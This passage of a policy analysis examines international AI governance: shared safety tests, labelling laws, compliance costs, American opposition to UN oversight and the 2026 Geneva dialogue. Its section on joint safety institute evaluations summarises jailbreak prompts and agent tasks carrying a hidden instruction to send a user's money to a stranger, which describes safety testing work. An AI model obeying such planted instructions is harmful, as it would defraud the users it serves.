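"Interoperability" also has more than one meaning. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, where systems can connect with each other, from regulatory interoperability, where rules deliberately overlap, for example because several countries have written the same standard into their laws. Guterres wanted countries to accept each other's test results even where their laws differ, which trade negotiators call mutual recognition. His proposal needs at least one legal change, because a regulator must have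 the power to accept a foreign result. The EU already has mutual recognition agreements with several countries for some industrial products.

### India's and Europe's labels for AI content

New Indian rules on AI-generated content came into force on the day Guterres spoke, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026). Online platforms that let people create or share such content must label it prominently. They must also embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier that links the content to the computer system behind it. They may not let anyone remove the labels or metadata, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. Lokmat Times' *Government makes it mandatory to label AI-generated content to counter deepfake* reported that the metadata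 duty applies "where technically feasible".

The EU's AI Act has its own labelling duties, which took effect on 2 August 2026. They cover deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

The two laws define synthetic content differently. India's covers audio, images and video, so an AI-written news article that needs a label in France may not need one in India. India also exempts routine editing and the good-faith creation of documents and educational material, as Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026) reported. The permanent identifier could cause trouble in Europe, because data protection law there would apply to it if it could be traced to a particular user. China has required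 labels since September 2025, but services there, unlike Indian platforms, can supply content without a visible label to users who ask for it and accept responsibility for labelling it.

A company can usually obey all three laws by making different versions for different countries, though this costs money. A true contradiction, in which obeying one law means breaking another, is rarer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in July that some countries have AI laws with "fundamentally contradictory rules", but gave no example alongside the claim.

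A shared test could help with part of this. Engineers could agree on how to measure whether a hidden mark survives video compression or a screenshot, and regulators in Delhi and Brussels could both use the results. But no test can determine whether a news article needs a label or whether the state should be able to trace a video, because those are political choices about privacy, free speech and trust in the news.

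Some lawyers want to go further than Guterres. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) argued that differences among European, American and Chinese rules create compliance costs, uncertain liability and pressure to keep data inside each country. It proposed harmonising the rules and creating safe harbours, which protect companies from penalties if they meet certain conditions. These measures would address more of the problem, but governments would have to give up far more control.

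### What divergence costs

Many estimates of the cost of AI rules don't measure fragmentation, which adds only the extra work that arises because rules differ. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) reports one estimate that complying with the EU AI Act costs up to 17 per cent of the total cost of an AI system, and another that it costs up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17 per cent figure dates from 2021, when the Act was only a proposal. More importantly, a company that sells only in Europe would also have to pay these costs, and they would remain if every country adopted the same rules.

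*SCITUS* (2026), a rare attempt to measure that extra work, collected data from 15 public and private organisations that each had to comply with the rules of about four Canadian jurisdictions. Doing this separately for each jurisdiction took 12 to 16 weeks per AI system, and cost $45,000 to $75,000 when the organisation needed outside experts. The organisations produced three to five sets of documents in which 60 to 70 per cent of the content overlapped. They also missed 15 per cent of the requirements on average, partly because the rules conflicted or were hard to interpret. The figures should be treated as rough, because the sample is small and *SCITUS* proposes its own unified framework as the remedy. Still, if there is this much duplication within one country, there is probably at least as much between India and Europe.

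The best evidence on whole economies concerns rules on data. The OECD's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation*, written with the World Trade Organization (WTO), modelled what would happen if all countries adopted the same approach to moving data across borders.

| What all countries do | Change in global GDP | Change in global exports |
|---|---|---|
| Fully restrict data flows | −4.5% | −8.5% |
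| Remove their rules on data flows | Nearly −1% | Just over −2% |
| Keep data flows open, with safeguards | +1.77% | +3.6% |

The 4.5 per cent loss assumes that no country lets data out, a far more severe restriction than having to repeat a safety test. A split between geopolitical blocs would cause a loss of a little over 1 per cent. Removing all the rules also makes the world poorer, because people trade less when they do not trust what happens to their data. This result is more useful to Guterres's argument because it supports his claim that common safeguards can help growth, though it does not show how much shared AI tests would add.

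Studies of the GDPR also suggest that the economic effects of regulation can be smaller than alarming figures imply. In one study, companies stored 26 per cent less data because of the law. But data is a small part of their production costs, which rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent in total, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Another study found that profits at technology firms fell by 2.1 per cent. The most reliable finding was that small firms bore most of the burden, while large ones gained from having fewer competitors.

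That finding supports the claim that a patchwork of rules widens divides, because a small firm has to spread the same legal work over fewer sales. Poor countries may lose too. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argued that some AI firms will leave entire markets rather than comply with another set of rules. People in those markets then lose access to the product. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*, as summarised by WITA, an American trade association, warned that AI could deepen economic divides unless countries prevent digital rules from fragmenting.

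The claim that fragmentation weakens safety has the least evidence. Companies might base themselves wherever the rules are weakest, and some of the requirements that Canadian organisations missed may have been important. But differences between countries' rules can also improve safety. If one large market sets a strict rule and a company prefers to make a single product, customers in countries with weaker rules also get the safer version. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI.

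### A start-up in three markets

A shared test could save Guterres's start-up from repeating the same tests in each country, but it would still need local checks. Suppose a company in New Delhi has built an assistant that answers patients' questions, and wants to sell it in India, France and Kenya. The costs here are invented for illustration. Approval in each country costs $20,000, of which $13,000 is for tests that are much the same everywhere and $7,000 is for local checks of the language, the names of medicines and the law. The common tests make up 65 per cent of the cost, which is in the middle of the range for overlapping documents in Canada.

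| Arrangement | Common tests | Local checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests in each country | 3 × $13,000 | 3 × $7,000 | $60,000 |
| One shared test plus local checks | $13,000 | 3 × $7,000 | $34,000 |
| One shared test and nothing else | $13,000 | None | $13,000 |

A shared test with local checks saves $26,000, or 43 per cent. In general, if the common part is a share *s* of the cost and the company sells in *n* countries, the saving is *s*(*n* − 1)/*n*. With ten countries the saving would be 58.5 per cent, but it can never exceed 65 per cent, because the company has to pay for the local checks in every country.

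The saving matters most for small markets. If the company expects to earn only $10,000 in a fourth country, it will stay out when a separate test makes entry cost $20,000, but it will enter when a shared test lowers that to $7,000. This is the best economic argument for Guterres's proposal, because the countries that gain most are those that companies would otherwise ignore.

The company may still fail to win approval. Suppose the shared test finds four unsafe answers in every hundred, and India accepts up to five but France only three. The company can sell in India at once but has to improve its product for France. It still saves money, because it knows how far it falls short without paying for a French test. If Kenya requires health data to stay in the country, the company would have to rent servers there even if its score were perfect.

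The arrangement in the table that is closest to what Guterres described is also the cheapest, because nobody checks whether the assistant gives safe answers in Kiswahili.

### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

Several governments have already tried to build shared tests. Their AI safety institutes, public bodies that evaluate advanced AI, formed an international network in 2024. In a pilot that November, the institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model on mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge, according to Korea AISI, South Korea's institute. The pilot showed that they could test in several languages but needed to align their methods first.

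The next exercise focused on safety in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Singapore's institute gave the prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and a third model graded the answers. People fluent in each language then checked the grades.

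On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 per cent. Resistance to jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in other languages. Compared with the best language, English results were about 8 per cent worse for one model and 14 per cent worse for the other.

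The automated grader also disagreed with the human reviewers more often in some languages than in others, on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Its most common mistake was to accept harmful answers because they began with a warning. In one case, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test required and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted this answer, but the human reviewer rejected it because it seemed to help and encourage the user.

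Canada's contribution shows why countries that share a testing method can still reach different verdicts. Its team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test for malicious use became invalid because the applicable law was different.

In July 2025 the network published the results of a third exercise, on AI agents. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led it (International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). One part dealt with cybersecurity. In the other, two agents each attempted 156 tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, this time including Hindi (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).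 Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

One agent passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other 23 per cent. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some cases, could not operate the tools, so these figures do not show how often the agents behaved safely. Overall, the pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only because one of the agents did better in it. The languages did not rank consistently across the different risks. With 156 tasks and a single run, chance alone can move a pass rate by about eight percentage points either way, so small differences between languages mean little. Translation added more noise, because a tool could fail for reasons unrelated to safety if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool.

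Automated grading was less reliable for agents than for chatbots. One grading model disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Both tended to grade more leniently than people, and they rated one task as harmless even though it required the agent to move money out of stolen accounts. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A start-up in New Delhi would therefore get its least reliable automated results in languages that many of its customers speak.

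The exercises also show that the world is far from having shared tests. India, China and the United States were not among the listed participants in the agent exercise, although American experts had helped with part of the previous one. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and the start-up Guterres mentioned is in India. Without these three governments, a shared test result would not count in some of the most important markets.

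### Whether safety travels between languages

Guterres said that "safety can travel with the technology", which could mean that a model's safety certificate is accepted in other countries or that the model behaves safely there. The first requires only that governments agree to accept the certificate. Safe behaviour may not carry over, because a model learns what to refuse largely from examples, and most of the examples are in a few languages. The Scientific Panel reported that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English.

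The joint exercises only partly support this. The models often did worse outside English, but they also had weaknesses in Japanese and Mandarin, which have plenty of text, and on privacy the problem was in English. A lack of training data is therefore only one cause. The language exercise tested two models from 2024, and newer ones may have smaller or different gaps. A company cannot predict how safe its product will be in a language from the size of that language, so it has to test.

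Translating an English test is often not enough. French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi speakers tend to avoid blunt refusals because they sound rude, and the models did the same. A grader that looks for "I cannot help with that" would miss a polite refusal. The dangers also differ by place. The Panel noted that an AI-assisted scam in East Africa may involve mobile money and a local language, which a list of prompts about stolen credit cards would not cover. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, showing how a shared test can make local knowledge available to everyone.

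People who speak the language also have to check the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' own account of the language exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), noted that automated results looked fairly similar across languages until experts read the answers and found errors, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. A checklist for researchers in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) covers whether people have evaluated at least some of the answers in each language, and whether those people's own biases could have affected the result.

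This is expensive, and it makes the $7,000 for local checks in the start-up example worth spending. It also means countries need their own reviewers. A government that accepts foreign certificates because it has no testers cannot tell whether those certificates are valid for its citizens.

### What standards bodies contribute

The Scientific Panel's task is to bring together existing research, so it can report that graders make more mistakes in Telugu but cannot write the procedure to correct this. Other organisations write standards, and the Panel's report lists two of them separately: SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and the engineers' association IEEE. Qinghua Lu, an Australian member of the Panel, also contributed to both the language and the agent exercises.

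ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. ISO/IEC 22989 defines basic AI terms. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and independent auditors can certify that a company follows it. The certificate shows that the company has procedures for finding and handling risks, but its medical assistant could still give unsafe answers in Hindi.

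The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act. Once the EU has formally recognised one of these standards, regulators presume that a product which meets it also meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way but must then show that its method is good enough. This presumption gives the test methods in European standards a legal effect that an ISO standard does not have by itself, although CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards. Their work on AI has run late, which was one reason for the delay to the Act's high-risk duties.

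A less formal document can serve a similar purpose. The EU's code of practice on labelling AI content is voluntary, but in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expected it to become an important reference point for showing compliance. A company in New Delhi could follow it without waiting for an agreement between India and the EU.

There are already too many AI standards to form a baseline. Faveri and colleagues cited a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and found that companies do not know which ones to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. The Panel could help, within its mandate, by assessing which test methods predict how a system behaves in use. Standards committees could then build on those methods, and regulators could decide whether to require them. In his speech, Guterres went from shared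 science to shared benchmarks without mentioning these intermediate steps, each of which can take years.

### Blind spots, worn-out tests and room for experiment

If every country relies on the same test, any fault it misses goes undetected everywhere. Suppose a test misses one dangerous fault in five. If three countries use three independent tests like this, and the company repairs whatever any of them finds, fewer than one fault in a hundred escapes all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), compared with 20 in a hundred with one shared test. The institutes encountered this problem when their automated grader accepted harmful answers that began with a warning in several languages, and only the human reviewers noticed.

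The calculation exaggerates the advantage of separate tests, because countries often use the same public questions and similar grading models, so their tests tend to miss the same faults. Sharing also frees money for a better check. In the start-up example, the company could spend $13,000 of its $26,000 saving on a second test, designed by different people to look for different faults, and still pay $13,000 less than it would for separate tests. If the two tests were independent, both would miss only four faults in a hundred.

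A shared test can also become less useful as models improve or are trained on the published answers. International agreement makes this worse, because an ISO standard typically takes about three years to write, while scores on a hard benchmark can rise several-fold in half that time. Countries can avoid much of the problem by agreeing on a procedure and replacing the questions regularly. The procedure would cover how to choose tasks, how many times to run them, who checks the grades and how to report uncertainty. Keeping the questions secret is harder. The institutes put the prompts from their language exercise in a public repository, where other governments can inspect them but developers can also train on them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the procedure and some sample questions, and let institutes in several countries keep the other questions private.

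A different objection is that variety is useful while nobody knows which rules work, because a single world law adopted now could spread a mistake everywhere. This is a good argument against uniform laws, but it is also a reason to use common measures of results. If India allowed software to screen eyes without a doctor and France required a doctor to check every scan, other countries could learn from the comparison only if both counted missed cases in the same way.

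## The American rejection of global governance and the UN's dialogue

Common tests for the most advanced AI systems will achieve little if the United States ignores them. The country has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). On the day Guterres called for common tests at the New Delhi summit, the head of the American delegation said there that his country rejected global governance of AI altogether.

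### Kratsios's case for local rules

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that governance should serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people" and therefore has to be local. He thought "bureaucracies and centralized control" would slow the adoption of AI, and he considered slow adoption the main obstacle to its benefits.

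He also accused international meetings, including the UN's Global Dialogue, of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said the world had left unused for decades. He argued that focusing on speculative risks protects large companies from competitors, shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and gives governments an excuse for tyrannical control.

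The argument for local rules holds for many uses of AI. India knows better than any international body what its farmers need from crop-advice software. But if a company publishes the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws, attackers can use it against hospitals in countries whose governments had no say in the release. Kratsios did not discuss this kind of harm.

Guterres had not proposed a world regulator that would have to approve every model. Kratsios's objection to bureaucracy would be strong against one, because companies would have to wait for permission and voters could not remove the officials responsible. Kratsios was also right that regulation can favour large companies, as the GDPR did, but shared tests would help small ones.

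His complaint about the Global Dialogue was premature. The UN had launched it on 25 September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, but its first full session was still more than four months away when he spoke. Tyranny is a real danger, but it comes mainly from national governments, which have police forces and courts, while the Scientific Panel can only publish reports.

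Guterres used nuclear energy to argue the opposite in Geneva in July, listing it with aviation and medicine as a technology that people trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account". Neither man offered evidence, but the history partly supports both arguments. Safety rules and public opposition made reactors more expensive, but international inspections made it easier for countries to sell nuclear technology abroad without spreading weapons.

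### The American objection at the UN

Eight days before the two speeches, the United States voted against appointing the Panel's members. Its representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations, and urged the organisation to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

The complaint about the mandate is weak. The UN Charter requires the General Assembly to initiate studies that promote international cooperation in economic, social, educational and health matters, which covers the Panel's work. The Assembly had also created the Panel without a vote six months earlier. The Panel may not study peace and security, the first of the American "core missions", because its mandate excludes military AI.

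The Panel's reports must be non-prescriptive, so it cannot dictate anything, but the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace objected that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", Newsday reported. A fairer question is whether the UN does this work well, since the Panel's conflict-of-interest disclosures are unpublished and its procedures are unclear.

Lovelace also said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. This worry has some basis. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, many governments are unelected, and China and Russia both supported the Panel. The administration had complained in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating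 on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). But the Panel's reports do not need government approval, which limits China's and Russia's influence over them. Concern about Chinese influence over standards is also a good reason for the United States to attend the meetings where people write them.

Kratsios's claim to be defending developing countries is also doubtful, because many of the governments he thought global governance would isolate were asking for more of it. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted the American request for a vote. It said the bloc had consistently called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that would give its members a fair part in governing AI.

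### How far the two speeches conflict

Guterres and Kratsios disagreed about the UN, but they agreed on more than the headlines suggested.

| Question | Guterres | Kratsios |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules? | Governments, informed by shared facts | Governments, mainly through rules for particular sectors and uses |
| Who sets technical standards? | Countries should agree on tests; he named no body to write them | Industry should lead, with support from the American government |
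| What should the UN do? | Supply evidence and bring governments together | He rejected global governance and criticised the Dialogue |
| What makes people trust AI? | Facts, human oversight and accountability | Safeguards for the public |
| What do developing countries need? | A $3 billion fund for skills, data and computing power, which he proposed the day before | American technology, with finance and technical volunteers |

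Guterres and Kratsios both wanted less fear of AI, but Guterres wanted to replace it with evidence and Kratsios with hope. Hope without evidence is the hype that Guterres warned about. Both also thought that clear rules help companies. Kratsios said policy frameworks that protect the public were "necessary" to earn the public's trust, and that the administration wanted a national framework covering children, workers and intellectual property.

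Kratsios described the international efforts he opposed as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". A shared test does not have to be either, since each country can still set its own limits. Kratsios himself announced a similar project, an initiative on standards for AI agents. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, would help develop "interoperable and secure standards" for these agents, wording that Guterres could also have used.

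The main dispute is therefore about who organises the work and whom other countries have to trust. A Chinese regulator is unlikely to accept an American standard written with American companies, even if it is technically excellent, and Washington distrusts a UN process whatever it produces.

Kratsios could reply that modest cooperation is how a world regulator would start, and some people do want one. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026) reports that Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, called for a path towards an AI governance agency at a side event in Geneva. Once countries have common tests, someone will propose common limits, and then a body to enforce them. But each step needs new consent, so the United States could accept the tests and refuse the rest. The more indirect risk for Washington is that the EU and other large markets could write a UN-backed test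 into their laws. American companies would then have to pass it to sell there, whatever their own government thought.

### The New Delhi declaration

The United States had refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit in 2025, and Kratsios's speech made another refusal seem likely. Common Dreams reported that, on the same day, India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said there was "huge consensus" on the New Delhi declaration and that he was seeking as many supporters as possible, hoping for more than 80. Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than many had expected, and that both the United States and China had endorsed it.

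The National (2026) reported that the first list of endorsers had 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit, bringing the total to 91. The endorsers include every member of the G7 group of rich democracies and the EU, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

The declaration covers seven subjects, including wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, human skills, and secure and trusted AI. It describes secure, trustworthy and robust AI as "foundational to building trust", but most of it is about spreading AI's benefits. It also includes a promise to respect national sovereignty and refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks.

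That wording explains how the United States could reject global governance on Friday and endorse an international declaration on Saturday. Brookings suggested that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding international rules and new governing bodies. This is plausible, and it would still allow much of what Guterres asked for in February, since a government can use a common test voluntarily. But signing a declaration that imposes no obligations is weak evidence that Washington is willing to act. Stronger evidence would be an American regulator accepting a foreign test result, or American experts helping to design a test with the UN.

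### India, China and the EU

India's government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), presented the declaration as an achievement for "AI for All", based on equity, access and global cooperation. India values sovereignty as much as Kratsios did, but does not see international cooperation as a threat to it. India has 22 official languages and few of the most advanced models, so cooperation is also a way to get AI that suits its people.

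China supports the UN's work and is also building its own organisation. Its representative at the General Assembly wanted the Panel to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue". In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in 2025. It will probably be based in Shanghai. No Western countries and few African ones took part, and some experts at a meeting that Tanner and colleagues described thought the project was mostly for show.

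The EU's position is closest to Guterres's. In its Geneva statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU welcomed the Panel as a "factual baseline", warned of a race to the bottom in which countries pursue technology at any cost, and complained that political debate about AI was moving faster than the evidence. But the EU also wants to lead in AI. The same statement promoted an "AI-first approach" and new computing centres, and the EU had just postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

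### Who came to Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres told the opening session that "193 nations" were taking part, but the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries, about 84 per cent of the membership. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Other counts range from 2,200 to 4,200, perhaps because several AI events took place in Geneva that week.

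The United States had called the Dialogue an overreach but still attended, sending a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, rather than a minister. She spoke about AI adoption and economic growth, and wanted industry to help shape standards because, she said, companies often understand the scope of AI development better than governments do. Her remarks were much milder than Kratsios's speech, but she conceded nothing to the UN.

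Guterres made several new proposals at the meeting. One was an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can use, submit to independent oversight, prevent their systems from making sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a person who can help. He also wanted large AI companies to disclose their water use, land use and carbon emissions. More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a network to share AI skills, and he said he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for a global fund.

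These proposals fit what many governments wanted. In consultations before the meeting, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Kratsios had identified a lack of money and technical skills as the main problems of developing countries, so he judged their priorities well on this point.

### Whether the Dialogue became technical

In February, Guterres said that the Panel's findings would help countries move "from philosophical debates to technical coordination". A reasonable sign of that shift in Geneva would have been an agreed list of terms, a test procedure that several countries promised to use, or a working group with a deadline for writing one.

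The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, instead reported four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Participants broadly agreed that AI offers great benefits if governments weigh them against its risks, that gaps in computing power, data and skills need sustained investment, that human rights and children need protection throughout an AI system's life, and that nobody can govern AI alone. The fourth area includes a call for "interoperable approaches" and for identifying "areas of possible convergence".

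The most concrete product was an improved UN AI Resource Hub, an online catalogue of the UN's own work that lists more than 1,000 projects and now includes a page for countries looking for training. At its launch, UN officials said that only 87 of 623 AI capacity-building projects involved more than one UN body, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The catalogue may help a ministry find a course, but it does not give countries a common way to test AI models.

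By this measure, the Dialogue did not become technical. Calling it a failure for that reason would be unfair, because the General Assembly set it up to discuss cooperation and share lessons, and gave it no power to adopt standards. The 163 delegations also had only two days, and had received the Panel's report less than a week earlier. Experts at the meeting described by Tanner and colleagues were fairly positive, and some saw Geneva as the first real chance for developing countries to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract.

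Smaller groups were also doing technical work. On 8 July, the UN's telecommunications agency held a workshop on testing at its AI summit in Geneva, and a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. European standards bodies approved the first of their AI standards during the summer. Such groups can agree on details more easily than a meeting open to every country, but their methods will not have the worldwide acceptance that Guterres wanted.

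Even a technical discussion would have exposed a political disagreement about what to measure. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of campaign groups asked for benchmarks based on human rights law "rather than vendor-led metrics". They wanted AI used in clinics, courts and welfare offices to meet minimum levels of performance for different groups of people. Strickland wanted industry to help shape standards. A benchmark based on average accuracy can rank two products differently from one based on accuracy for the worst-served group, so choosing a benchmark is partly a decision about fairness.

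The Dialogue has little time to settle this. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair its second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any later sessions. A realistic aim would be a working group on one test, such as how to measure whether a chatbot responds safely to a child in distress. Child safety was among the subjects on which participants in Geneva agreed most, and Kratsios had put protecting children first among the aims of America's national framework.

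### American cooperation outside the UN

The United States is more open to international cooperation on AI than to the UN's version of it. In June, the State Department official Jacob Helberg said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He added that the administration had not decided how to proceed, Nextgov reported.

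That kind of cooperation would soon require shared measurements. To warn each other about models that are unusually good at breaking into computers, allies would have to agree on what counts as unusual and how to test for it. Addressing Helberg's practical concerns would therefore take something like the technical part of Guterres's plan, with a smaller group of countries in place of the UN.

Washington already leads such a group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. At the group's June 2026 summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI that favoured growth. Ten new partners, including the EU and Germany, joined the initiative, bringing the number of signatories to 24. Many governments evidently see no contradiction between working with Washington and supporting the UN.

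Events that summer also weakened Kratsios's promise that countries could gain independence by buying American technology. "They build it; it's yours," he had said of American companies' infrastructure. But after the American government held up the release of Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, many Pax Silica members wanted assurances that they would keep their access to advanced American models, which Washington could restrict even if they owned the data centres.

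The administration does not seem to have softened its position on the UN since then. In early December, ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) listed AI among the subjects dividing the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France).

### What Guterres asked for in November

While the American position stayed much the same, Guterres's demands grew. In New Delhi, he wanted countries to agree on how to test systems and measure risk. In Geneva, he repeated this and added that they should agree on how to "assign responsibility", a legal matter. He also called for "common baselines" for frontier systems, the most advanced AI models. Later that month, he told an AI conference in Shanghai that governments should base common approaches to testing and risk management on international law, according to Global Issues'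 *Guterres*.

He went furthest on 24 November, when he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and "the safeguards those risks demand", Xinhua reported. He also wanted them to work towards a multilateral framework for AI risk management with "credible and independent oversight".

In February, "baseline" meant shared findings and methods, but the later baseline for frontier systems sounds more like a minimum that each system must meet. Countries that agree on safeguards as well as tests give up part of the freedom that made the February proposal easy to accept.

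Kratsios's objections therefore fit the November speech better than the New Delhi speech. No existing UN body is suited to carrying out independent oversight. The Panel summarises research and cannot inspect companies, and the Dialogue is a meeting with one session left. Guterres did not say who would carry out the oversight, whether countries could refuse it, or what would happen to a company that did not comply. His framework could still be voluntary, like the AI risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, but voluntary oversight would do little about a company that declined to take part.

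There are good reasons to ask for more. The Panel's July report had made the risks look more serious. If one country requires strong safeguards and another requires none, people in the first are still exposed to models from the second, and a common test would reveal that danger but not remove it.

But calling for an international overseer makes it harder to win agreement on shared tests. American officials who suspect that such tests lead to international control can now quote Guterres in support. He would have had a better chance with two separate proposals, so that Washington could join the work on tests without appearing to endorse an overseer. Progress on either may also depend on China. The experts Tanner and colleagues reported on doubted that the UN would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses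 an open-weight model.

### The end of Guterres's term

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. In his farewell address to the General Assembly in September, he asked whether countries would govern AI "before it governs us" (Lederer, 2026, *What will the next leader of the UN need*). As of 4 December, nobody knew who would succeed him and take over his AI policy.

A candidate for secretary-general needs at least nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development agency, led the tenth informal poll on 30 November with 11 votes in favour and four against, including two from permanent members, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight in favour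 and five against, but only one permanent member opposed her. If the Council cannot decide in time, a senior UN official might run the organisation temporarily, some diplomats told ABC News.

The United States can veto any candidate to succeed Guterres, including one who promises to continue his campaign for AI oversight. The ballots are secret, and there is no evidence that AI policy has influenced the voting. Washington also has financial influence. It owes the UN billions of dollars, and the resulting shortage has already forced deep cuts to humanitarian and development work, which makes a large new AI body unlikely for now.

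The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the 2027 Dialogue, so neither depends on the next Secretary-General's support. Guterres's child safety pledge and his call for independent oversight have no Assembly mandate, so a successor could drop either one without a vote.
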